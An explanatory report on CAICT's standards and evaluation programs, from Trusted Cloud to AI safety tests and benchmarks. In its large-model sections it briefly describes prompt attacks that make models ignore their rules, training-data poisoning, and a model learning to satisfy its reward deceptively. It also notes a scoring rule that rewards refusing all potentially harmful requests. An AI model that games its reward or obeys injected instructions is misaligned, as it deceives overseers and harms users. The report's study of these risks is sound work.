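# He Baohong and CAICT's AI standards, certification and industry evaluation programs

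## He Baohong, CAICT and how China sets technical standards

He Baohong (何宝宏) is the chief engineer of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT, 中国信息通信研究院), a research institution directly under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). He previously directed the academy's Cloud Computing and Big Data Research Institute (the "cloud institute"). The institute writes technical standards with companies, tests their products against the standards, and publishes the names of the products that pass. It began with cloud services, which rent out computing over the internet, and later moved into artificial intelligence.

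A technical standard is a written agreement on what a product should do, or how to describe and measure it. Most Chinese standards for cloud computing and AI are not legally binding. They matter because ministries promote them, buyers can ask for them, and organizations such as CAICT turn them into tests with published results.

### Posts and public statements

In August 2013, He Baohong, who holds a doctorate, was director of the Internet Center at the ministry's telecommunications research institute, later renamed CAICT. Alibaba Cloud's *He Baohong*, a rough translation of a press interview from that month, records his views on big data, which was then a fashionable subject. He said the term had no clear definition and the business was not yet an industry, only a small development within cloud computing. He thought cloud computing had already been through its own bubble and was developing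 along practical lines. He still expected big data to succeed because it met a need.

By May 2018 he was head of the cloud institute. At a big data trade fair that month, he said more than 80,000 projects using blockchain, the shared-ledger technology behind cryptocurrencies, had been launched worldwide. Only 8% were still active, and the average project had lasted about 1.22 years, according to China Money Network's *Chinese Official Says Blockchain Projects Globally Had Average Life Span Of 1.22* (2018). The cryptocurrency news site Bitcoinist quotes his conclusion that governments were "accelerating their efforts to establish unified standards" so that such projects could reach real use. This is an argument for his institute's work, but the figures do not prove it, because software projects also fail for lack of users or money and a survival rate does not show why they failed.

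On 12 September 2026 he spoke as CAICT's chief engineer at the China Computing Power Conference about where to build data centers and how to run them, according to *中国信通院总工程师何宝宏：构建差异化算力布局体系* in the financial newspaper 证券时报 (Securities Times). He said regions that already have plenty of computing power should improve what they have, while regions rich in resources should take on work that need not happen in real time, such as training AI models and storing rarely used data. He said new AI computing centers should include storage and networks from the start, and he called for liquid cooling and better rules on pricing and trading computing power. The ministry's chief engineer, Zhong Zhihong, rather than He, addressed standards at the conference, promising faster work on a guide to computing-power standards.

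The exact dates of He Baohong's directorship and promotion are undocumented. He was director in May 2018 and had been promoted by September 2026. He had probably left the institute by July 2026, when a deputy was running it. His titles and speeches show that he led the institute, but not which standards he drafted or which tests he designed, so credit for the programs goes to the institute unless a document names him.

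### CAICT and its ministry

CAICT (中国信息通信研究院) dates from 1957. It is a public institution (事业单位), a state-founded body that provides a service such as research but lacks a ministry's power to make rules. *中国信息通信研究院加入云安全联盟,成为全球会员* (2021), a notice from the Cloud Security Alliance's Greater China arm (云安全联盟大中华区), lists CAICT's fields as strategy, planning, policy, standards, and testing and certification. CAICT's catalog of services for the government's infrastructure drive, *新基建产品手册* (2020), has nearly the same list and offers research and support to local governments and companies. CAICT thus advises the ministry on policy, helps write the standards that follow from that policy, and tests the industry's products.

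The sources give little information about who pays for this. Chinese public institutions can be funded by the state budget, by fees or by both, and the 2021 profile does not describe CAICT's income, so it is unclear how much CAICT depends on fees. This matters for judging the tests because a tester that depends on fees has a reason to keep its customers happy.

Yu Xiaohui's career illustrates the academy's tie to the ministry. In 2014 he was its chief engineer, the senior post He Baohong now holds, according to *YU Xiaohui*, a speaker's profile from ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency. The academy's English name was then CATR. By July 2021 he was president of CAICT. On 23 September 2026 he opened a trade exhibition as a vice minister of MIIT, as 周 (2026) reported for the state news agency Xinhua in *工业和信息化部：加快信息通信网络和行业智能化升级*.

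Schemes that rate companies were also useful to MIIT as a regulator. *云服务行业信用管理蓝皮书（2018年）*, a "blue book" on the creditworthiness of cloud providers (栗, 徐 and colleagues, 2018), described how the ministry, under State Council orders to simplify administration, was moving from advance approval to supervision during and after the event in the telecoms sector. MIIT drew up two lists to restrain companies that broke the rules, and it encouraged industry bodies to build "positive" credit systems in which companies could earn a good reputation. The blue book reviewed cloud providers on their records of misconduct, self-regulation efforts and the trustworthiness of their services. Three CAICT units wrote it, including the cloud institute, and a self-regulation committee for cloud providers holds the copyright. Tests and ratings could partly replace licensing as a way to supervise companies, at least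 those that wanted to be seen to behave well.

Li Wei (栗蔚), the first name on that blue book, was running the cloud institute by July 2026. *WAIC 2026“从大模型到智能体：迈向自主智能新纪元”论坛圆满举办* (2026), a report on the news site 财讯网 about a forum in Shanghai on 18 July, gives Li's title as deputy director "in charge of work", the usual Chinese wording for a deputy who runs a unit without the director's title. The report calls the unit the Cloud Computing and Digitalization Research Institute, so "big data" was no longer in the name.

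By then, several parts of CAICT worked on AI. The same report names Wei Kai (魏凯) as director of a separate Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, whose founding date is undocumented but which existed by July 2026. *视频｜中国信通院人工智能研究所巫彤宁：AI要落地，标准要先行* (王, 李 and 王, 2026) shows its deputy director, Wu Tongning, explaining a government program for companies that supply AI applications and taking questions on Chinese AI standards at an industry conference in October. The cloud institute also still worked on AI. At the Shanghai forum, Li Wei presented its evaluation scheme for AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks by using software tools. CAICT's East China branch launched its own agent projects the same day. Other units have labels outside AI too, so a CAICT label in 2026 may come from a unit that He Baohong never ran. The 2021 profile, for example, describes a networking team in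 the academy's Technology and Standards Research Institute with test brands such as "SD-WAN Ready" and "IPv6+ Ready".

### The tiers of standard

Chinese standards for cloud and AI fall mainly into three tiers. (Provinces and single companies also issue standards, which play little part here.)

| Tier | Who issues it | Legal force | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| National | The state standards authorities | Mandatory (code GB) or recommended (GB/T) | GB/T 45288.1-2025, general requirements for large AI models |
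| Industry | A ministry, for its own sector | Recommended | MIIT's standards for electronics (SJ) and telecoms (YD) |
| Group | An association or alliance | Voluntary | Standards that an industry association publishes for its members and others |

China's Standardization Law, which the legislature revised in 2017, requires everyone to follow mandatory national standards but only encourages the use of recommended ones. A recommended standard can still become binding when a regulation cites it or a customer writes it into a contract.

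Standards for large AI models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots, are at the non-binding end of this scale. The China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), another MIIT body, lists the national standards in force or in preparation for these models in its *National AI Standardization Work Report* (2025). The list runs from general requirements and test methods to models for steelworks, ports and power grids. The entries with a code are recommended standards or "guiding technical documents", which are weaker still, and a company can ignore either kind without breaking the law.

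On 26 August 2026, Xin Guobin, a vice minister of MIIT, told a press conference that China had formulated nearly 200 key AI standards, according to Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026). *工信部：我国已经有近200项人工智能关键标准成功研制* (2026), from the financial news service 财联社, reports that the ministry presented the figure under governance, alongside trials of AI ethics review in several cities. Neither account explains what makes a standard "key" or breaks down the total by tier or drafting body, so the figure indicates the size of the field but not CAICT's part in it. For comparison, guidelines that MIIT and three other ministries issued in 2024 set a target of more than 50 new national and industry standards by 2026, to be used by over 1,000 companies.

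Counts of international standards need more caution. In November 2026 the Guangdong newspaper 南方都市报 put the number of international AI standards drafted under Chinese leadership at 78, in *我国牵头制定78项人工智能国际标准* (2026). But in a July 2025 report, CESI credited China with 96 of the 100 standards from one ITU group on multimedia applications of AI, and with 9 of the 81 from the joint AI committee of ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies. That makes 105, well above the later figure. The two counts plainly follow different rules, so they don't show a trend. CESI's figures are more useful for comparing the two venues. China dominates AI standards in the ITU group but contributes modestly at ISO and IEC, where the European Union led 31.

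### Two ministry bodies, two channels

CAICT and CESI both report to MIIT and draft standards for cloud and AI, but they work mainly through different committees. CAICT does much of its drafting through the China Communications Standards Association (CCSA), which prepares industry standards for the ministry to issue and publishes group standards in its own name. CESI works mainly through the national committees that prepare GB/T standards.

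Li Wei's career shows how closely CAICT and CCSA are linked. MWC Shanghai's speaker biography *Wei Li* lists Li as deputy director of the cloud institute, leader of CCSA's working group on cloud standards and chair of a second CCSA committee, on cloud standards and open source. It also credits Li with more than 50 international and industry standards. An institute that tests products thus supplies the leader of the group that writes the criteria. The testers know exactly what each clause means, but no independent party checks whether the criteria are too easy or suit the companies that helped draft them.

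The national standards authorities approved an AI subcommittee of TC28, the information technology committee, in March 2020. It covers the same ground as the joint ISO and IEC committee and has working groups on subjects from chips and trustworthiness to mining and finance. Another TC28 subcommittee, SC38, handles cloud computing. In May 2026 SC38 met for four days in Changsha, where CESI and partners including China Construction Bank and Alibaba Cloud began to revise 11 voluntary national standards from 2019. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, lists them in *SAC/SC38 Cloud Computing Standards Week Tackles AI Cloud and Space Computing*. They cover subjects such as service quality, purchasing and the transfer of data between clouds. Companies help draft these national standards too, so CAICT is not unusual in involving them.

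The boundary between the two bodies is loose. MIIT has its own AI standards committee, MIIT/TC1, and CESI is a vice-chair. An official guide from April 2025, *云计算综合标准化体系建设指南（2025 版）*, organizes cloud standards into one system by subject, covering foundations, technology, services and applications.

CESI also tests products. By July 2025, its benchmark for large models, LMBench, had been used to evaluate models from ten organizations, including Alibaba, Baidu and China Mobile. The results went into a "whitelist" to help state-owned enterprises choose a model. The whitelist reaches buyers more directly than a published list of passes, and it puts CESI in competition with CAICT for the same suppliers' attention.

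### Evaluation and certification

Companies that pass a CAICT test often announce that they have won a "certification" (认证), but the word has a legal meaning in China. Under the State Council's Regulations on Certification and Accreditation, a certification body formally attests that a product, service or management system conforms to a standard or technical requirement, and it needs the state regulator's approval to do so. Manufacturers cannot sell some goods without certification. An evaluation (评估 or 评测) is less formal. An organization tests or reviews a product against a published document and reports the result. A company that skips an evaluation loses the publicity and perhaps a customer who wanted to see the label.

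Trusted Cloud (可信云), the cloud institute's first label, shows how "evaluation" and "certification" are used interchangeably. After CAICT and CCSA hosted the Trusted Cloud conference in Beijing in July 2022, China Telecom's cloud company, 天翼云, used both words in one headline. Its *2022可信云权威评估公布* (2022) announced the results of an authoritative "evaluation" and claimed ten "certifications", four of which concerned security. In September 2023 the company reported top-level "certifications" from CESI in a program whose name means "cloud benchmark evaluation". According to 天翼云 (2023), CESI built the program by taking specific indicators from national and group standards.

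CAICT lists certification among its fields of work, but Trusted Cloud is called an evaluation. A supplier that calls it a certification in a headline does not make it one in the legal sense. Without a certificate from an approved body, it is safest to assume that such an announcement means the product passed a voluntary test.

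## Trusted Cloud: how the first label worked

Trusted Cloud (可信云) was created to address customers' distrust of cloud providers. A company that rents computing from a provider puts its data on machines it cannot inspect. In January 2014, the American research firm Forrester cited surveys in China in its note *Government-Certified Public Cloud Providers Can Ease Cloud Concerns In China*. The surveys found that buyers hesitated to use cloud services mainly because of concerns about privacy, the location of their data, loss of control and security. Forrester expected the new label to ease those concerns.

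### Origins

A working group formed in May 2013. Its members were MIIT's telecommunications research institute (later CAICT), the three state telecom operators, large internet companies and equipment makers, according to 环球网's *2014可信云服务大会在京召开 披露首批认证名单* (2014). The Cloud Computing Development and Policy Forum, an industry body, set up the group under the guidance of the ministry's communications development division, according to Ping Cloud's *Trusted cloud service certification*. After six months of talks, the members agreed on the first version of a standard. The forum and another industry body, the Data Center Alliance, jointly organized the label, and the research institute carried out the evaluations. Some companies that later earned the label had therefore helped write its criteria.

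The first ten qualified providers appeared on a list on 17 January 2014. In July the organizers held their first Trusted Cloud conference in Beijing and gave certificates to 19 providers for 35 services. China Daily (2014) reported that the ministry itself had granted the certificates, but 环球网 describes the ministry as the guide and the two industry bodies as the organizers. The label was voluntary, and a customer's legal rights still came from the contract, so Forrester was overstating when it told buyers that service terms were now "guaranteed by government policy and protected by law."

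He Baohong, head of the Internet standardization office at the research institute, was one of the label's public representatives in 2014. At the launch, he spoke to China Daily about the market, not the tests. The institute estimated that China's public cloud market would grow by 31.9% that year to 6.28 billion yuan, about $1 billion. He said the government was spending more than 50 billion yuan a year on information technology, and that "adequate spending will help boost the cloud industry in the coming years."

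Gao (2014) reported in *Certificate clears way for cloud service providers* that most foreign vendors, including Microsoft, IBM and Amazon, did not apply. Microsoft's cloud was still included indirectly, because 21Vianet, the Chinese company that runs it in China, was on the list.

The industry body behind the label later changed, though CAICT was involved throughout. Microsoft's *China TCS* credits the evaluation to a working group of the Cloud Computing Open Source Industry Alliance (云计算开源产业联盟), which also ran the 2022 conference for CAICT and the standards association CCSA.

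### How an evaluation works

Tencent Cloud's *Trusted Cloud Services Certification* (2018) lists the three documents that governed the original evaluation: a reference framework for cloud service agreements, an assessment method and a set of operating rules. The framework came first because the evaluation starts from the service level agreement, the part of a cloud contract in which the provider promises, for example, how much of the time the service will work and what it will pay if the service fails.

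The assessment method has 16 indicators in three groups:

| Group | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Data management | Durability of stored data; destruction; migration to another provider; confidentiality; the customer's right to know about its data; openness to review |
| Service quality | Functions; availability; ability to scale up and down; recovery from failure; network performance; accuracy of metering |
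| Customer's rights | Changes to and termination of the service; compensation; limits on the user; the provider's exemptions from liability |

Tencent Cloud says these cover about 90% of what a provider needs to promise or tell its users. English versions of the list have 17 entries, apparently because they split "changes" from "termination." The set may have varied at first, since ChinaCache (2015) counted only 13 indicators for the hosting and storage services it had put through the evaluation in early 2014.

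Ping An Cloud divides the process into three stages: writing the standard, evaluating the service and having experts review the result. A provider enters each service separately, so its server rental can earn the label even if its database service has not. The provider discloses its terms under each indicator, and the evaluators check whether these promises meet the requirements and whether the provider can keep them. Neither Ping An Cloud nor 环球网 identifies the experts or explains how they decide.

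The organizers also monitored services after they passed. In 2014 they began tracking the availability and performance of individual cloud hosts (rented virtual servers) and the status of application platforms. A mark lasted one year, and the monitoring data fed into the next review. Users could look up which services had passed, and some of the monitoring results, on the alliance's website. This was probably the most useful part for buyers, because they needed measurements to judge a provider's promise of high availability.

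Results come out at a conference, usually in July, though in the early years the alliance also released batches between conferences. In February 2015, ChinaCache announced that it was in a third batch.

The published descriptions of the 16 indicators do not include pass marks. A buyer could learn that a service met the label's criteria for durable storage, but not how durable the storage had to be. Pass marks for some later tests are public. For the "gold" mark in operations and maintenance, a provider must meet at least 180 of 213 items, or about 85%, according to Huawei Cloud's *Trusted Cloud Service (TRUCS)*.

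According to 环球网's 2014 figures, 33 providers had inquired about or entered 54 services, of which 35 passed. The pass rate would be 65% if all 54 had entered, but some providers only inquired, so the true rate was higher. Neither 环球网 nor the 2018 blue book on cloud providers' creditworthiness states a fee for the evaluation or names a service that failed or lost its mark.

### From five categories to dozens of marks

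The 2014 evaluation covered five kinds of service: cloud hosts, object storage, databases, application platforms and block storage. The list seems to have grown quickly, judging by Tencent Cloud's certificate numbers. The first two digits appear to stand for the type of service, with 01 to 05 matching the original five. By 2018 the company held a certificate beginning with 13, for private connections between data centers. It also had separate certificates for private cloud and operations.

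The organizers added tests for new types of product and for particular customers, such as government and finance. They also added tests of how a provider runs its business, including its security and risk management. In 2017 they introduced an evaluation of hybrid cloud, in which a customer combines its own machines with rented ones. Huawei Cloud says it has marks for more than 30 products and services.

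Host grading was the most substantial addition because it ranked services, while the basic mark only showed that they had passed. The blue book by 栗 and colleagues sets out seven levels, from two stars to "five stars plus." The basic level depends on the service's age, its size, the availability the provider promises and the availability found by monitoring. To earn a plus, a provider also needs good enough security and operations, the ability to allocate resources quickly, and enough separate zones (groups of data centers that can fail independently). A simpler four-level scheme leaves out age and size, which favor established companies.

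In the 2017 round, only 15.1% of nearly 100 groups of hosts earned four stars or more, according to 天翼云 (2017). By August 2018, the blue book listed 60 zones from 14 providers at that level. Services may have improved, or companies may have submitted more of them. The blue book does not report how many zones fell short, so the two figures do not show whether the test became easier.

### The example of Tianyi Cloud

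Tianyi Cloud (天翼云), the cloud business of the state operator China Telecom, has taken part in Trusted Cloud since the beginning. Its cloud hosts and object storage passed the evaluation in July 2014. It also won the conference's only award for government cloud services, and 天翼云 (2014) called this a step toward becoming the preferred supplier for government purchases.

It added block storage and load balancing, which spreads traffic across servers, and in 2017 it passed for databases, content delivery and virtual desktops, bringing its product marks to seven. It also had the gold mark for operations, a separate assessment of host security and the top host grade, and was in the first group to pass the hybrid cloud evaluation. That year it won an award for industrial cloud services, its fourth sector award after government, education and medicine.

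Along with its ten marks in 2022, 天翼云 received five "best practice" awards. Two were for its work in industry and government, two were for its networking and storage technology, and one went to a customer, a Shanghai company. 天翼云 reported that by then more than 66 of its resource pools had five-star-plus ratings, and that it had over 15 industry-specific marks and more than 20 best-practice cases.

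Those totals make the label less useful for choosing between leading providers, though it can still help to screen out a weak one. In 2017 about 15 groups of hosts in the industry had four stars or more, and five years later a single provider claimed over 66 pools at the top level. A buyer comparing two large providers will find that both have dozens of marks.

### Marketing, tenders and credit ratings

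Companies' announcements show the label's marketing value. With so many categories and awards, several providers can claim to be first or unique. Microsoft described 21Vianet as the provider with the most Trusted Cloud certifications in China, and said 21Vianet's 2017 prize for hybrid cloud innovation was the only one of its kind. Tianyi Cloud advertised its own hybrid cloud pass from the same conference.

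Government contracts were the larger incentive to get certified. Industry sources told China Daily in 2014 that a certificate would guarantee companies a place in government procurement. At the first conference, Wang Lida, director of the procurement center for central state bodies, said the label had removed the biggest obstacle to selling cloud services by providing assurance of their security. With the research institute's help, the center had already prepared a plan for choosing designated cloud suppliers and was about to start a pilot. Huawei Cloud still describes the label as an important consideration in government procurement.

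In actual tenders, some public buyers manage without the Trusted Cloud label. *公有云服务* (2021) is a tender for a public cloud service from a research center of the China Geological Survey, with a budget of 2.3 million yuan. Its scoring table gives points for a telecom quality certificate, a national information security qualification and a high grade under the police ministry's system for protecting information systems, but none for Trusted Cloud. *云计算服务采购项目* (2023), a 300,000-yuan tender from Tsinghua University's graduate school in Shenzhen, does not mention the label in its requirements or scoring, though it awards up to nine points for staff with project management certificates. Two tenders can't establish how often buyers ask for the label.

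Regulation also made the label more important. In January 2015 the State Council issued what DigiChina translates as *Opinions Concerning Stimulating the Development of Cloud Computing Innovation* (2015), which the blue book cites as the policy basis for third-party evaluation of cloud services. By 2018 the host grades counted toward a 100-point credit rating. A provider received the full 35 points for service capability if at least half of its domestic zones had five stars, and 25 if at least half had four. Another 35 points depended on self-regulation and 30 on a clean record with the ministry.

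A good credit rating could benefit a company. 栗 and colleagues wrote that credit had been an important factor when companies were recommended to the securities regulator, the central procurement center and investors. MIIT was also considering fewer spot checks of annual reports for highly rated companies.

### The assessor and its partners

CAICT writes the criteria, tests against them, and hosts the event where the winners collect their awards. It also works with those winners on other projects. At the 2022 conference, just after Tianyi Cloud received ten marks, the company and the cloud institute launched research for a white paper on how state-owned enterprises should move to the cloud. The institute was thus working with a company it was supposed to judge impartially, on a subject in which that company had a commercial interest, since state-owned enterprises are among the customers it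 wants.

The 2018 credit rating had a similar problem. CAICT had organized 55 companies, including China Telecom, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and Tencent Cloud, into the self-regulation committee that oversaw the rating. The committee's leadership reviewed each applicant's self-regulation, and the score for service capability came from CAICT's host grades. Up to 70 of the 100 points therefore came from CAICT or the committee. All eleven companies that received the top rating, AAA, were committee members. The blue book published only the AAA results.

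Procurement rules treat this kind of overlap more strictly. Under the Tsinghua tender, a supplier that wrote the specifications or did testing for the project can't bid on it. Trusted Cloud's founders let companies help write the standard and then apply for the label. One practical reason to allow this is that a standard written without the providers might require things no service can deliver or measure. The public list of indicators, the expert review and the monitoring also limit how far an evaluator could favor a partner, although outsiders can't check the review.

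None of these ties proves that CAICT changed a result. 栗 and colleagues did not discuss the conflict of interest but recommended more work on whether the credit rules were fair to small and medium-sized providers.

### 2025 and 2026

The label was still active in 2026, when the organizers held their thirteenth conference, which works out to one a year since 2014. The market had changed greatly by then. The cloud institute's *云计算产业发展研究报告（2026 年）* put China's cloud industry at more than 1 trillion yuan in 2025 and identified AI as the main source of new growth.

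Trusted Cloud expanded into token services following that growth. Tokens are the small pieces of text that AI models read and write, and suppliers commonly charge by the token. On 3 June 2026 CAICT announced that token products from the three state operators were available on the China Computing Power Platform, according to the industry newsletter *网信产业动态周报* (2026). Tianyi Cloud offered one version for developers and small businesses and another for individuals and households. Later that month the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA) began setting up a working group on token services. CAICT led the preparations with 22 organizations, including Huawei Cloud and all three operators, according to the same newsletter.

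The 2026 conference was also the first "Token Cloud Service Conference" and included the first results for such services. One platform that passed came from CITIC Telecom, a Hong Kong-listed company, and gives business customers access to many AI models through a single service. CAICT tested how it manages tokens, connects to models, routes requests, meters and bills usage, monitors itself and handles security. The platform met all 27 required items, according to 网易's *CITIC Telecom's Smart TiTu Platform Receives Authoritative "Trusted Cloud Certification" from CAICT* (2026), a company release. At the same event, a CITIC Telecom subsidiary and CAICT launched a research program on token services that includes work on standards.

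The test followed a document numbered Q/KXY ACM005-2026. In China, "Q/" normally marks an enterprise standard, which a single organization issues for itself. If this document is one, its criteria did not need approval from a national committee, a ministry or an industry association.

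## Trustworthy AI: the 2021 white paper, large-model tests and standards

CAICT extended its evaluations from cloud services to AI in April 2021, when it invited Chinese companies to submit products to its first official "Trustworthy AI Evaluation," the start of the Trusted AI label (可信AI). Testers could check the promises in cloud contracts, but there was no agreed way to measure fairness or explainability. For that reason, *Beijing’s Approach to Trustworthy AI Isn’t So Dissimilar from the World’s* (2021), a commentary from the American think tank MacroPolo, predicted that the first tests would be crude and would improve with time.

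### The 2021 white paper

Three months later, CAICT and JD Explore Academy, a research lab of the online retailer JD, set out the ideas behind the label in their *White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2021). CAICT released the paper at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, according to He Wei's China Daily article *More responsible, trustworthy technology called for* (2021).

The white paper sets out five properties an AI system should have: it should be reliable and controllable, be transparent and explainable, protect data, make clear who is responsible for what, and serve a diverse range of people. The first property echoes a 2018 speech by Xi Jinping, quoted in the preface, on keeping AI secure, reliable and controllable. MacroPolo found that the full list matched a framework from the consulting firm Deloitte almost exactly and was close to the OECD's definition.

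The technical measures that CAICT and JD recommended include federated learning and differential privacy, which both protect data. In federated learning, several organizations train a shared model by exchanging model updates while each keeps its own data. Differential privacy adds random noise to a calculation so that the result is almost equally likely whether or not any one person's record is included. Both methods limit what an attacker can learn about the people in the data, but they don't stop someone from fooling a finished model with misleading input, which requires separate defenses and tests.

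The white paper also recommended more legislation on trustworthy AI, commercial insurance for AI, and caution in research on artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's). Insurers could use test results to measure risk when setting premiums. CAICT also had an interest in the advice on legislation. In its service catalog from the same month, *产品服务导册* (2021), it offered testing, certification and consulting, and said it had led or supported the drafting of 17 national and 112 ministry documents since 2013.

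The title page credits CAICT and JD Explore Academy but names no individual and no institute within CAICT, so there is no basis for crediting the white paper to the cloud institute or He Baohong. The cloud institute's name does appear on a December 2023 study of large models.

### From principles to tests

CAICT's Wang Yuntao (2023), in *Trustworthy AI framework and best practices*, told the UN trade and development body, UNCTAD, that "empty talk" about trustworthy AI was not enough. Programmers find ethical problems hard to solve, Wang argued, and some scholars accuse companies of publishing principles as "moral whitewashing." Wang's slides expand the five properties of 2021 into measures for design, testing and operation. The tests match the properties roughly as follows:

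| Property | Test or review |
|---|---|
| Reliable and controllable | Security and robustness tests |
| Transparent and explainable | Reproducibility test |
| Data protection | Review of whether the company collects, uses and stores data lawfully |
| Clear responsibility | Traceability test |
| Diversity and inclusion | Fairness test |

Some of these tests measure only part of the property they test for. For example, a system can give the same result every time without anyone being able to explain it. Wang also listed an "interpretability assessment" but did not describe how it works.

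The longer examples in the slides are design advice. For recommendation feeds, Wang suggested learning from what users dislike. Few users report dislikes, so a company can supplement those reports with recently shown items that nobody clicked. For synthetic video, Wang recommended a visible label for viewers and a hidden watermark that lets regulators trace the source.

Robustness is the easiest property to trace from principle to test. It began in 2021 as part of "reliable and controllable." Wang's slides define a related quality, stability, as the ability to resist malicious attacks. *大模型可信赖研究报告*, a December 2023 study by the cloud institute and the Chinese AI company SenseTime, covers deliberate attacks in its security tests and uses robustness tests for disturbances such as typing errors. Testers misspell words, replace them with synonyms, add irrelevant text or change the meaning of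 the prompt, then check whether the model's answers stay consistent and stable.

A tester might ask for the boiling point of water, then ask again with a typing error and an irrelevant sentence about football. A robust model gives the same answer both times. If the tester changes the question's meaning, the correct answer may change too, so the test needs a different rule, which the study does not supply. The study also does not set how many variations to try or what share of answers must stay the same. An evaluator has to decide both before the method can produce a pass or a fail.

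### The 2023 study of large models

SenseTime and the cloud institute began the study in September 2023 and interviewed companies that supply and use large models. Ant Group, Alibaba and Baidu contributed. They did not score or rank any models. They mapped the risks and collected the industry's remedies, sorting both by where the risk arises:

| Source of risk | Example | Remedies |
|---|---|---|
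| Software framework | An attacker exploits a flaw to steal the model or its training data | Regular scans for flaws; a protected area of the processor |
| Data | Poisoned, biased or personal data enter the training set | Checks on sources; poison detection; removal of personal details |
| Model | A user's prompt tricks the model into ignoring its rules | Attack tests, followed by further training |
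| Output | The model invents a drug dose, or a user makes a fake that nobody can trace | Review by software and people; watermarks |

The study treats testing as part of training. Developers feed the results into reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. This can fix real faults, but if developers train on the kinds of question that evaluators ask, a higher score on the next evaluation may partly reflect familiarity with the test. SenseTime and the cloud institute recognized a related danger, that a model may learn to satisfy the reward system deceptively without adopting the intended values.

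The appendix presents safety products and practices from SenseTime, Ant, Alibaba and Baidu, all of which wrote or contributed to the study. SenseTime, for example, reports that its detector for faked images exceeds 99% accuracy on mainstream datasets. As with Trusted Cloud, CAICT was working with suppliers in a field where it also sets tests. The study is a useful guide to what these companies were doing in 2023, but it gives no independent evidence of how well their measures worked.

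It also acknowledged that China had few standards for testing large models and lacked effective tools. CAICT had started its own series of standards for evaluating the technology and applications of large pre-trained models. According to the study, the fourth part was China's first standard on the trustworthiness of large models. The national standard on testing, however, came from a different group.

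### How a national standard tests a large model

The Standardization Administration of China's *人工智能 大模型 第2部分* (2025), or GB/T 45288.2-2025, took effect on 28 February 2025. The national information technology committee, TC28, proposed and oversees it. The foreword lists more than 70 drafting organizations, but CAICT is not among them. CESI comes first, the usual place for the lead drafter, followed by universities, research institutes and many companies, including Ant, Baidu, SenseTime, Alibaba Cloud and China Telecom's Tianyi Cloud.

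The standard divides a model's abilities into understanding, with 30 typical tasks, and generation, with 16. The tasks cover text, images, audio and combinations of them, from classifying a document to producing a video with sound. An evaluation has four main steps:

1. The tester selects tasks for the type of model. A text model starts with basic tasks such as answering questions, translating and summarizing. If it passes, it can go on to "enhanced" tasks such as mathematics and writing code.
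2. The tester builds a dataset with at least 200 items for each ability, combining public and new material.
3. The tester runs the set three times and averages the results.
4. Software scores the answers against a key, trained people grade them, or another large model acts as judge with people checking its work.

For many understanding tasks, the score is accuracy:

Accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN)

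True positives (TP) and true negatives (TN) are items that the model correctly puts in or leaves out of a category. False positives (FP) and false negatives (FN) are items that it wrongly puts in or leaves out. The standard warns that accuracy is unreliable when one category is much larger than the other. Suppose 190 of 200 messages are harmless and a model calls all 200 harmless. Its accuracy is 95%, though it has missed every harmful message. Recall, TP / (TP + FN), is the share of harmful messages that the model finds, which here is zero. The standard uses both recall and accuracy for some tasks, including information extraction and matching pictures with text.

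People grade open-ended writing from one to five, overall and on eight qualities: relevance, completeness, usefulness, coherence, consistency, following instructions, truthfulness and harmfulness. Robustness is assessed mainly under consistency, where a model earns five points if its answers stay logically consistent when a tester repeats the question later or rewords it. On harmfulness, a model earns five points if it strictly refuses all potentially harmful requests. Harm includes bias, violence, illegal content and content that conflicts with China's "core socialist values," so a high score partly reflects compliance with Chinese political requirements.

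The standard includes no common dataset and no pass mark, even for the basic tasks that a model must pass before it is tested on the enhanced ones. Two laboratories could follow the standard, write different questions and give the same model different scores. The standard makes testing more orderly, but a buyer comparing two models still needs results from the same test set.

CAICT led the proposal for an industry standard on managing the risks of AI systems, according to its 2026 report on AI safety governance, *人工智能安全治理研究报告*. The planned requirements cover a company's organization, procedures and risk controls throughout the life of a system. GB/T 45288.2 covers a model's answers instead, so a company could do well under one standard and badly under the other.

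National standards work on trustworthy AI also takes place outside CAICT. According to SESEC, TC28's AI subcommittee has had a working group on trustworthiness since August 2020. A researcher from the Chinese Academy of Sciences' software institute leads the group, with deputies from SenseTime and two other companies, and its projects include a standard on the robustness of neural networks. SenseTime has taken part in the cloud institute's study, the national working group and the drafting of GB/T 45288.2. Companies like SenseTime carry ideas between CAICT's programs and the national standards work, even where CAICT and CESI work separately.

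CAICT is more prominent in writing about international standards. Wei Kai, the director of its AI institute, co-led the World Internet Conference's *全球人工智能标准发展报告* (2025) with John Higgins of the International AI Governance Association. Five of the seven people on the writing team came from Wei's institute, and Wang Yuntao was a contributor. The report found that standards for technical performance were advancing faster than those for safety and governance, partly because countries regulate AI differently and take longer to agree. This work helps CAICT influence how others see the field, but it is different from drafting the standards.

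### AIIA: a shared benchmark and voluntary commitments

CAICT does much of its safety work with companies through AIIA, the AI industry alliance, and the two share staff. The profile *Naying Hu* on AI Standards Hub, a British standards website, lists Hu as a senior member of the safety and governance department in CAICT's AI institute and as head of the governance group in AIIA's safety committee. Hu was also on the writing team for the World Internet Conference report.

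CAICT and more than 30 organizations started AI Safety Benchmark, a safety test for large models, through the alliance. It has over a million test items and more than 20 attack methods, according to CAICT's 2026 report. The original version covered prohibited content, data security and social ethics. Version 2.0, from 2025, covers content, protection, applications, usage scenarios and frontier risks. A separate set of more than 15,000 items tests models that write code. CAICT built it from fragments of open-source projects and added malicious instructions. The items cover nine programming languages and 13 attack methods.

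The AI institute has also tested how often models state falsehoods or contradict the material a user gives them. It found rates above 10% for language models and above 30% for models that also handle other media such as images. The figures show that the problem is common, but buyers can't use them to choose a product because CAICT does not name the models or give the number of questions.

In December 2024 CAICT drafted and released a set of AI Safety Commitments through AIIA. By January 2026, 22 companies had signed. The commitments cover six subjects:

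- risk management
- model security
- data security
- infrastructure security
- transparency
- research on frontier safety

In July 2025, 18 companies disclosed 43 examples of their practices, such as how they organize safety teams, attack their own models to find faults and respond to emergencies. There were six subjects to cover, and the companies averaged fewer than three examples each. If each example relates to one subject, at most five companies can have covered all six.

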